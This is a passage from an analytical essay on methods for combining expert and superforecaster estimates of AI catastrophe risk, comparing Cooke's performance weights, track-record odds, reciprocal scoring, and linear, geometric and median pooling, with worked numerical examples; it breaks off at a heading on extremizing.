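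Performance weights gave the pooled distribution the best combined score in 26 of those panels, equal weights in three, and averaging the experts' quantiles in four. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such comparisons favor performance weights because the analyst judges the result using the same formula and the same seed questions that set the weights.

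Cross-validation sets the weights on some seed questions and tests them on the others, which removes the advantage of reusing the same questions. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014 for every possible split of the questions, and performance weights still performed better. The weights lose some calibration on fresh questions, and their lead grows with the number of questions used to set them. But these tests rely on Cooke's combined score, so they can't persuade anyone who doubts that score.

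Clemen (2008) and Flandoli and colleagues (2011) objected that the calibration score is not proper, and that a different set of seed questions can change the weights considerably. Supporters of the method reply that with a well-chosen cutoff the combined score is proper in the long run, so an expert who answers many questions does best by stating what she believes. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) repeats a simpler objection from Bolger and Rowe, that the weights are uncertain too and equal weights avoid that problem.

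Calleo raises another problem that matters a great deal for AI. The chi-square test assumes that the seed questions are unrelated, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If one common cause pushes all the answers up, a well-calibrated expert can score very badly because of a single surprise. In simulations with 30 fairly strongly related questions, 26% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, instead of the expected 5%. With 100 such questions the figure was 62%, because each extra question added much less evidence than the test assumes.

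Calleo estimates that in three real social-science panels, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Correcting for this overlap takes judgment, because an analyst who sees history unfold only once cannot fully distinguish an expert's bias from an unusual turn of events.

### What could serve as seed questions on AI risk

Seed questions should come from the subject itself. In an early test, teachers at a technical training institution beat their students on technical questions but did only about as well as them outside their field, and scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict scores on technical ones. Most superforecasters earned the title on geopolitical questions, so that record alone is a weak reason to prefer their judgment on AI. Forecasters with good records also don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group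 with outstanding results in competitions, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster does.

Seed questions about benchmark scores are the easiest to write, because the answers arrive within a year or two. But the camps already agree fairly closely on how capable AI will become. They disagree more about whether serious damage would grow into a catastrophe, so better seed questions would test that. An analyst could ask how long developers take to stop an AI system that has escaped their control, how often governments pass binding rules within a year of an incident, or how the final damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack compares with the first estimate. Both camps should approve the list before anyone answers, because the choice of questions strongly affects the weights.

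LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, already asks panelists for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for many quantities, which would make four bins of 25% each in Cooke's model. The institute instead uses a rule that scores each quantile separately, as Murphy and colleagues explain. For a 25th percentile, the rule penalizes a forecast that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, because the true value should fall below it only a quarter of the time. This rule is proper on every single question, so it avoids one of the objections to Cooke's score.

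### The tournament's 38 scored questions

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct test of whether forecasters who are more accurate in the short run tend to hold a particular view of long-run risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including some on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

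The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, more than five times the gain from choosing the best group over the worst.

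Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule and no better than the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This makes such scores less useful for judging AI risk, because someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen will look accurate until something unusual does.

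The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter. A modest link could still exist, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's accuracy score, which pulls the correlations toward zero. But the tournament's overall results give an analyst no reason to move far from equal weights.

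### A weight of 65 to 1

On AI progress the two groups did differ. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened on three benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
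| MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Probability theory gives a simpler way than Cooke's model to turn these numbers into weights. The analyst starts with even odds on the two groups and multiplies them by the ratio for each result. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so the experts get 98.5% of the weight and the superforecasters 1.5%. If the concerned camp gets the experts' weight and the skeptical camp gets the superforecasters', the combined estimate in the running example is 0.985 × 20% + 0.015 × 0.12%, or 19.7%, compared with 10.1% under equal weights.

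Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each result was a separate surprise to both groups. In fact all four probably had one main cause, which is that language models improved faster than most people expected. Someone who underestimated that would miss all four. The analyst can allow for this by shrinking the evidence to fewer effective questions, much as Calleo does for Cooke's score:

| Unrelated questions the four results are worth | Odds for the experts | Pooled risk |
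|---|---|---|
| Four | 65 to 1 | 19.7% |
| Two | 8 to 1 | 17.8% |
| One | 2.8 to 1 | 14.8% |
| None | 1 to 1 | 10.1% |

The true figure is probably nearer one than four, which already takes away about half of the increase.

An analyst who picks these four questions leaves out 34 others, including some on green technology, where the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. An analyst can reasonably favor AI questions as better evidence about AI risk than hydrogen prices, but she should choose the questions before seeing the results, because choosing afterward lets her get almost any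 weights she likes.

The four results also concern what AI can do, not how much harm it will cause. An earlier invented example split each camp's forecast into a chance of rapid progress, 60% for the concerned camp and 10% for the skeptics, and a risk of catastrophe at each speed. If the analyst applies the odds of 65 to 1 only to the chance of rapid progress and weights the camps equally on the risks, the pooled chance of rapid progress is 59%. The pooled risk of catastrophe is 15.4% if progress is rapid and 2.5% if it is slow, so the overall risk is 10.1%. With equal weights on every part, the overall risk is 7.0%. Applied only to the chance of rapid progress, the benchmark results therefore add about three percentage points to the overall risk instead of nearly ten.

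Finally, the tournament's domain experts are a different group from the concerned camp. Their median for extinction from AI was about 3%, while the concerned camp's median for existential catastrophe was 20%. If the analyst applies the weights to the groups whose track records produced them, the pooled extinction risk rises from 1.7% to 3.0%. The superforecasters match the skeptical camp more closely, because most of its members came from that group, but the institute chose those members for their low forecasts.

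More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' rises ninefold. If he doesn't, it falls by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

### Forecasts that have come due since

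LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030, and 60% by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed a day later, using several checking programs, that every step was valid.

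The result is of limited use for weighting the groups, because experts, superforecasters and the public had given similar answers. If two groups gave an event the same probability, their relative weights don't change when it happens. The panelists may also have had different events in mind. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many low forecasters argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. Some of the low answers therefore reflect the rules rather than a low opinion of AI.

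The 2023 project matches the running example more closely because the two camps answered a similar question. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving a famous open problem by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. If the institute's judges accept that the Riemann proof counts, the same rule doubles the skeptics' weight relative to the concerned camp's, and the pooled risk falls from 10.1% to 6.7%. The benchmark results favored the concerned camp instead. Neither calculation deserves much trust, since one question about mathematics is very weak evidence about extinction, but together they show how much the answer depends on which results the analyst uses.

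Other groups also expected the breakthrough much later. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that many of them don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected it somewhat earlier.

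Todd (2026) scored a wider set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In LEAP, the median expert expected the best AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, but the best score reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

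These comparisons are biased toward finding underestimates because they include forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed. AI can exceed a 2030 forecast in 2026, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030. Only questions whose deadlines have passed give a fair comparison, and on those the evidence that experts did better than superforecasters is weaker. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on the economy as a whole, and those effects matter more for harm than benchmark results do.

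Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of a separate, mostly worried group of 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against an actual 82%). They expected the combined annual revenue of three AI companies to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

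Many of these forecasters gave 80% ranges, which allow a rough check on calibration. The ranges contained the true value 70% to 87% of the time on six of the seven questions, and 58% of the time on revenue. That is a good result for a group with alarming views. But the survey had no comparable group of skeptics, and forecasters who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected it later. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited forecasters mainly through its X posts and monthly newsletter, so people who follow AI closely probably dominated the sample.

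Comparing individuals would teach an analyst more than comparing groups. On the Millennium question, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the same people later forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the institute could check whether those who were more accurate on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of the risk. Murphy and colleagues made an early attempt with members of the public whose accuracy they knew from other studies. They found only weak links between past accuracy and forecasts about AI, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.27. On the Millennium question, less accurate forecasters tended to expect AI to do better.

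### Reciprocal scoring

For questions that won't resolve in time, the tournament rewarded people for predicting other people's answers. In the basic form of this method, called reciprocal scoring, the organizers divide forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other group's median. If she thinks the other group is trying to answer well and interprets the evidence as she does, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth. She therefore has a reason to work hard and answer honestly even if nobody ever learns the answer.

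*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that tested this on questions with known answers. Ezra Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to no incentive, a proper scoring rule or reciprocal scoring. Those under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those under the proper rule. They spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people under the proper rule. But they had to predict the answers of a separate team of superforecasters, not another half of the same crowd, so the experiment is better evidence about matching a skilled team than about two groups predicting each other.

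The reasoning fails when the groups are camps. A member of the concerned camp who has read the skeptics' forecasts knows that their median is about 0.12%. If the institute pays her to predict that median, she should answer 0.12%, whatever she believes about the risk. She could earn a perfect score this way, so the score couldn't be used to judge whether her own 20% forecast was sensible.

The tournament avoided part of this problem by asking for people's own forecasts separately, so each person's view of the risk could be compared with how well they predicted everyone else's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that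 people who predict others well probably understand their opponents' arguments best, which would make their low estimates more credible.

A simpler explanation also fits these numbers. Suppose two participants each assume that everyone thinks as they do, and one believes the risk is 1% while the other believes it is 32%. The actual medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so the first participant misses by 0 and 5 percentage points and the second by 31 and 26. The first seems far better at judging other people's views, but only because her own view happens to be close to the medians. The tournament's organizers did find that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was, as this explanation predicts. The scores would also be the same whether the true risk was 1% or 30%, because they measure only how well participants predicted other people's views.

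The samples were also small, with at most 16 of the tournament's 80 experts in each fifth, so a few very high forecasts could account for much of the 32%. A better test would be whether, among people with similar views of the risk, those who predict others' forecasts more accurately also do better on resolved questions. If they do, an analyst could use reciprocal scores to choose among members of the same camp. The scores still would not help her choose between camps, because the camp closer to the overall median would have an advantage whether or not it was right.

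## Averaging probabilities, averaging odds, or taking the median

Track records give an analyst little reason to trust one camp more than the other, so she may prefer a formula that combines the forecasts without adjusting them. The three common choices are linear pooling, geometric pooling and the median.

Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

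pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

With a weight of one half for each camp, this is the 10.06% calculated earlier.

Geometric pooling takes the weighted mean of the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled log-odds = w₁ × log-odds₁ + w₂ × log-odds₂ + …

The camps' log-odds are −1.39 and −6.72, which average −4.06. That corresponds to odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives the same odds.

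An evenly split panel has no single median, because its two middle forecasts are 0.12% and 20% and any number between them has half the panel on each side. Statisticians usually take the midpoint, which is 10.06% on the probability scale and 1.7% on the log-odds scale, so using the median still requires choosing between averaging probabilities and averaging odds.

The two averages also respond differently when a camp changes its mind. If the skeptics lowered their forecast a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the linear pool would still be about 10%, but the geometric pool would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. If the concerned camp doubled its forecast to 40%, the linear pool would double to about 20%, while the geometric pool would rise only to 2.8%.

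### What each rule preserves

With linear pooling, the parts of a risk add up to the whole. Suppose each camp splits its forecast of existential catastrophe into extinction and unrecoverable collapse, with these invented numbers:

| | Concerned camp | Skeptical camp | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 15% | 0.02% | 7.51% | 0.59% |
| Unrecoverable collapse | 5% | 0.10% | 2.55% | 0.72% |
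| Either one | 20% | 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.70% |

The two geometric figures add up to 1.31%, not 1.70%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a starker example. Exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Geometric pooling gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, and the median gives each event 25%, for a total of 75%. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of research on pooling, only weighted arithmetic means and a slight generalization of them always give an event the same probability as the sum of its sub-events.

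An analyst can repair the geometric pool by pooling the camps' probabilities for each outcome on a stated list, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. *Geometric Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg) defines the rule this way. The answer then depends on the list. The camps' pooled risk is 1.70% if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 1.38% in total if the list is "extinction", "collapse" and "neither", even though no camp has changed its estimates.

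Geometric pooling has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the analyst pools before or after new evidence arrives. Consider again a finding that is five times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. It raises the concerned camp to 56% and the skeptical camp to 0.6%. Pooling those two figures geometrically gives 8.0%, and so does taking the geometric pool from before the finding, 1.7%, and multiplying its odds by five. Linear pooling gives 28.1% if she pools after the update and 35.9% if she pools before it. The median also has this advantage on a yes-or-no question, because multiplying everyone's odds by five leaves the same person in the middle.

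Defenders of linear pooling can reasonably reply that the finding also bears on which camp to believe, since the concerned camp considered it about 1.8 times as likely as the skeptics did. If the analyst therefore raises the concerned camp's weight from 50% to 64%, linear pooling gives 35.9% whether the analyst updates or pools first. The geometric pool gives the same answer in either order with fixed weights, so it gives no extra weight to the camp that predicted the evidence better.

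Under geometric pooling, one forecast of exactly zero forces the pool to zero whatever everyone else thinks, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Under linear pooling, a single zero in a panel of ten makes the result only a tenth lower than it would be without that person. But linear pooling is sensitive to high forecasts, since one person at 20% keeps a panel of ten at 2% or more even if the other nine say zero.

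In geometric pooling, one person's zero forces the combined probability to zero, which is sometimes right. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, someone tosses a coin twice. You see that the first toss is heads, and a friend sees that the second is tails. Each of you can rule out two of the four possible sequences, and only heads-then-tails remains. Geometric pooling gives that sequence 100%, while linear pooling still gives some probability to sequences that one of you has ruled out. But nobody has observed anything that rules out an AI catastrophe. A zero on that question is usually a small number rounded down, and if an analyst takes it literally, the pooled result depends on how one person rounded.

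### The dispute over extinction risk

Many forecasters recommend geometric pooling as the default. They argue, among other things, that linear pooling wastes information when a well-informed forecaster has good reasons for a very low estimate. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 10% and a well-informed insider puts it at 0.1%. If the insider said 0.01% instead, the linear pool would stay near 5%, but the geometric pool would fall from 1.0% to 0.3%.

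The argument depends on the premise that more extreme forecasts come from better information, which can be true. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* ran a simulation in which experts watch the same situation develop but stop at random moments. Those who watched longest had the most information and tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and geometric pooling beat linear pooling over a wide range of settings.

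The essay itself gives an example in which the premise fails. Two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 coin tosses. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, although her number is less extreme. The skeptics' 0.12% could likewise reflect a starting assumption that most dramatic predictions fail, rather than special knowledge. In that case it deserves no extra weight for being small.

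The philosopher Toby Ord objects to geometric pooling because he thinks it leads to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is a gamble worth 500 if it succeeds. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the certain option. The geometric pool is 1%, which makes it worth about 5. If the second expert said 0.0000001%, the geometric pool would make the gamble the worse choice even with a prize of 500,000. Ord finds this absurd, since one of the two trusted experts thinks there is a 10% chance of winning.

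His objection also assumes that one of the experts is roughly right and the decision-maker doesn't know which. Under that assumption, linear pooling follows from the rules of probability. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you play a game with a 1% chance of winning or one with a 49% chance. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Over many rounds you win 25% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of the two chances, and gain $5 a round on average. If you relied on the geometric pool of 1% and 49%, which is 9%, you would refuse to play. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the same condition, that averaging probabilities is correct when one of several alternatives applies and each forecast describes one of them.

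They also show when geometric pooling is exact. One case is when two forecasters start from even odds, hold independent evidence and both overstate its strength twofold. Another is when two people have drawn samples of equal size and the analyst wants the average of the samples. Neither case fits the camps, which saw largely the same evidence but started from different places. For people with different starting points, Pettigrew and Weisberg show that geometric pooling is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the starting points and then applying everyone's evidence. They note that you might want to use a colleague's evidence but keep your own starting point.

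Critics can also construct cases where linear pooling looks foolish. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the average is 1%, and tickets look worth buying. A reply under the same essay uses the same numbers for a different question, whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people estimate the odds from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the tenth person deserves nearly all the weight, but you can't tell this from the estimates alone because they are the same in both examples.

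The same problem lies behind the disagreement about AI. A skeptic could reach 0.12% by giving the concerned camp's worldview a 0.6% chance of being right and seeing no risk otherwise (0.006 × 20%). A linear pool with equal weights replaces her 0.6% with 50%. A policymaker may have grounds for doing that, but it is a judgment about the camps' credibility, which the arithmetic doesn't justify.

Ord also argues that no formula can work from the numbers alone. In his example, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and put the third player's chance of winning at 50%. Either would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it and the right answer is 100%. But any average of 50% and 50% is 50%. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) likewise write in *Combining Predictive Distributions*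 that the theoretical ideal is to combine the forecasters' information rather than their forecasts, though they accept that this is seldom feasible. They also prove that linear pools tend to be too spread out. If forecasters are calibrated and differ because they know different things, their linear pool is not calibrated, which is one reason to push pooled forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

For some decisions, the analyst should work out the consequences of each expert's probability before averaging. Suppose two experts put an institution's yearly chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%. They expect it to last 10 years and 1,000 years, which averages to 505 years. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 5.05% and an expected lifetime of about 20 years. With AI, the order doesn't matter for a one-off decision whose benefit is proportional to the probability, such as whether to pay for a safety program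 that would cut the risk by a tenth. Averaging the benefits calculated under each camp's view gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities first (linear pooling). The order may matter for a plan that depends on how long civilization will last.

Most participants in the dispute agree that linear pooling suits mutually exclusive models of the world, and that geometric pooling suits considered judgments from people who are all trying to weigh all the considerations. The two camps disagree about how the world works, so they are closer to the first case, while members of a single camp are closer to the second.

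### Whether tests on ordinary questions carry over

The other argument for geometric pooling is that it has done well on questions with known answers. Satopää and colleagues (2014) combined forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A forecaster later ran the same comparison on 847 resolved questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, with these average Brier scores (lower is better):

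| Rule | Every forecast counts equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The geometric pool scores better in both columns. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved the linear pool by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric pool did.

This test provides limited evidence about how to combine extinction forecasts. The analysis used probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it included nothing as low as 0.12%. Metaculus users also tended to overestimate the chance of the events they were asked about, which favors any rule that gives lower probabilities. In the early years the crowd was also underconfident, which favors any rule that gives more extreme probabilities. When forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two averages typically differ by three percentage points or less, so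 most of the test provides little evidence about a case where they differ by a factor of six.

Other tests favor learned weights. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events. They sorted the forecasters into 16 comparison groups and asked whether a pair of weaker ones could match the best in each group. With linear pooling and weights learned from separate questions, a pair did so in 11 groups and came within 5% of the best Brier score in all 16. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can also correct forecasters who are too high or too low overall. The team found that learning the weights mattered and that adding more models did not consistently help. Learning weights this way requires questions with known outcomes, so nobody can do it for human extinction.

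The best way to pool also depends on the scoring rule. An analyst could toss a coin to pick one of the two camps and report its probability. Under the Brier score, reporting the linear pool beats this strategy by 0.0099 on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other report guarantees as large a gain. Under the log score, the geometric pool guarantees the largest gain, 0.095. As earlier examples showed, the log score distinguishes between tiny probabilities and the Brier score hardly does. Someone who sees practically no difference between 0.12% and 0.0012% therefore has a reason to pool linearly, and someone who thinks the difference matters has a reason to pool geometrically.

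A more relevant test would use only questions on which the camps are as far apart as 20% and 0.12%. About five out of fifty such events should happen if the linear pool is right, and about one if the geometric pool is right. Organizers of expert panels could collect such questions over a few years, though the results would still be about ordinary events.

### The same survey, 1.6% or 9.7%

A 2022 essay shows how much the result can depend on the formula. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. It put the chance of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, once such systems exist, at 15%, and said that a figure such as 3% would greatly change its priorities. In a survey for the essay, 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk gave probabilities for six steps that would all have to happen for a catastrophe, from strong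 incentives to build such systems to a permanent loss of human power.

A simulation then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric pool of the 5,000 results was 1.6%, well below the fund's threshold, and their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, well above it.

The arithmetic mean can be checked against the product of the six average answers, which it should approach because the computer picked each step's answer independently. The author calculated that product as 9.74%, which supports the higher figure. The small gap is due to sampling and a few missing answers.

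The 1.6% fails a different check because it is too low to be consistent with the essay's other figures. The essay describes the 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, with a 7.6% chance that the risk in our world exceeds 35%. Those high-risk worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk. If the results are possible worlds, the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, as in the coin-toss game.

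The geometric pool makes more sense if the results are the opinions of forecasters. But then the computer should not have mixed different people's answers. Suppose Aida gives 10% to every step and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average is 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.6%, because most mixtures include some of Aida's low numbers. The survey's results shift in the same direction:

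| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's own six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Geometric pool | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The geometric pool is also sensitive to a few low answers. Removing extreme answers, as a reader suggested, raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. The essay's main point was that any average hides how lopsided the distribution is, which is fair, since about half of the 5,000 results were below 3%. But much of the spread comes from disagreement between respondents, so the low results don't show that the true risk is probably low. The arithmetic mean was the better summary for the fund's purpose of finding fair betting odds.

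### Who is on the panel

All three formulas depend on who gets invited if each person has one vote. Take a panel of 40 people in which every concerned member says 20% and every skeptic says 0.12%:

| Panel | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 concerned, 10 skeptical | 15.0% | 6.2% | 20% |
| 20 concerned, 20 skeptical | 10.1% | 1.7% | Anything from 0.12% to 20% |
| 10 concerned, 30 skeptical | 5.1% | 0.45% | 0.12% |

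Swapping the sizes of the two camps changes the linear pool by a factor of three, the geometric pool by a factor of 14 and the median by a factor of 167. When the camps are nearly equal, the median depends on the choice of one or two panel members. With 21 concerned members and 19 skeptics, the median is 20%. If two concerned members become skeptics, it falls to 0.12%, while the linear pool falls from 10.6% to 9.6% and the geometric pool from 1.9% to 1.5%.

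A few extreme forecasts barely move the median, which is an advantage when most of the panel clusters around one value. When the panel has two clusters, the median falls in the larger one and doesn't show that the other exists. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the forecasts before averaging, another common safeguard, can also hide the smaller cluster. If only four of the 40 members are concerned about AI risk, this rule removes all four.

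### How wide the spread is inside each group

Members of real panels give different forecasts, even within the same group. In the 2022 tournament's raw forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer among 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero. The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together. Nearly all were between one chance in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far below that range. The answers of the 15 experts on general long-run risk differed by a factor of about ten to a hundred.

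Disagreement was greater over shorter periods. The AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The groups' medians differed by a factor of 8 for 2100, about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. One reason may be that people who agree that an event is extremely unlikely have little practice estimating how unlikely it is.

When forecasts are this spread out, the choice of formula matters even within a single group. Across all the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, converted to yearly risks and with zeros left out, the arithmetic mean was 0.12% a year, 22 times the geometric mean of 0.0055%. The median was 0.013%.

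Six superforecasters answered exactly 0, and before using geometric pooling the analyst has to delete those answers or replace them with a small probability. Replacing them with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million would cut the geometric pool of the 88 forecasts by a factor of about four, but would hardly change the linear pool. The analyst should therefore set a minimum probability before seeing the data, and also show the result with a different minimum.

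### Pooling inside each camp first

One remedy for the panel problem is to pool in two stages. The analyst first finds one number for each camp, then combines these numbers with weights that don't depend on the camps' sizes. With 30 skeptics or 300, the result is still 10.1% or 1.7%, depending on the formula. She can also use a different formula at each stage, such as a median or geometric pool within each camp and a linear pool between camps.

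The first stage still matters. The 2023 project's final forecasts give these results with equal weights for the two groups:

| Rule inside each camp | Concerned | Skeptical | Linear pool of the camps | Geometric pool of the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 23.8% | 0.46% | 12.1% | 3.7% |

Using each camp's mean instead of its median raises the linear pool by a fifth but more than doubles the geometric pool, because the most worried skeptics pull their camp's mean up to almost four times its median.

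Two-stage pooling also requires someone to draw the camps' boundaries. Even in the 2023 project, which recruited people for their opposing views, the two groups' ranges almost met. In a wider field, many people would fall between the camps. If the analyst adds a third camp at 3% and weights all three equally, the linear pool falls from 10.1% to 7.7% and the geometric pool rises from 1.7% to 2.1%. If the analyst instead splits the skeptics into two camps with different reasons for the same 0.12%, and gives each a third of the weight, the pools fall to 6.7% and 0.71%. The result is harder to steer if members of both camps agree on the boundaries before anyone forecasts.

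The weights between the camps are harder to settle, since neither camp would accept an even split. A policymaker can instead ask which weight would change her decision. Suppose she would act on any risk above 3%. The linear pool exceeds 3% once the concerned camp has about 14% of the weight, and the geometric pool only once it has about 61%. If she is confident that the concerned camp deserves more than 14%, and accepts that one camp or the other is roughly right about the world, she can act without settling on an exact weight. If the weights she finds plausible fall on both sides of the threshold, pooling won't settle the decision, and she may do better to leave the forecasts unpooled.

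## Extremizing a pooled forecast

Linear pooling, geometric pooling and the median always give a result within the range of the forecasts, but sometimes the right answer lies outside it. Suppose three people give an event a 50% chance, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. All three rules give 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33, so someone who had all three would reach odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

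Extremizing tries to recover this lost confidence by moving the pooled forecast further from a reference point. In the common version the reference point is 50%, and the analyst multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor d:

extremized log-odds = d × pooled log-odds

A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. A larger factor pushes it toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, and a smaller one pulls it toward 50%. In the example, d = 3 gives about 93%. If the three people had all read the same news story, the right factor would be 1 and the forecast would stay at 70%.

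In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. The first is that each forecaster lacks some of the information others have. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) explain in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* that a sensible forecaster allows for the evidence she lacks, and averaging leaves everyone's caution in the result. The second is that random errors pull an average of probabilities toward the middle, because someone whose best estimate is 95% can miss by a lot on the low side but by only five points on the high side. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the geometric pool largely avoids this second problem. To extremize the camps' geometric pool of 1.7%, an analyst therefore has to argue that the camps hold different information.

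### How well extremizing has worked

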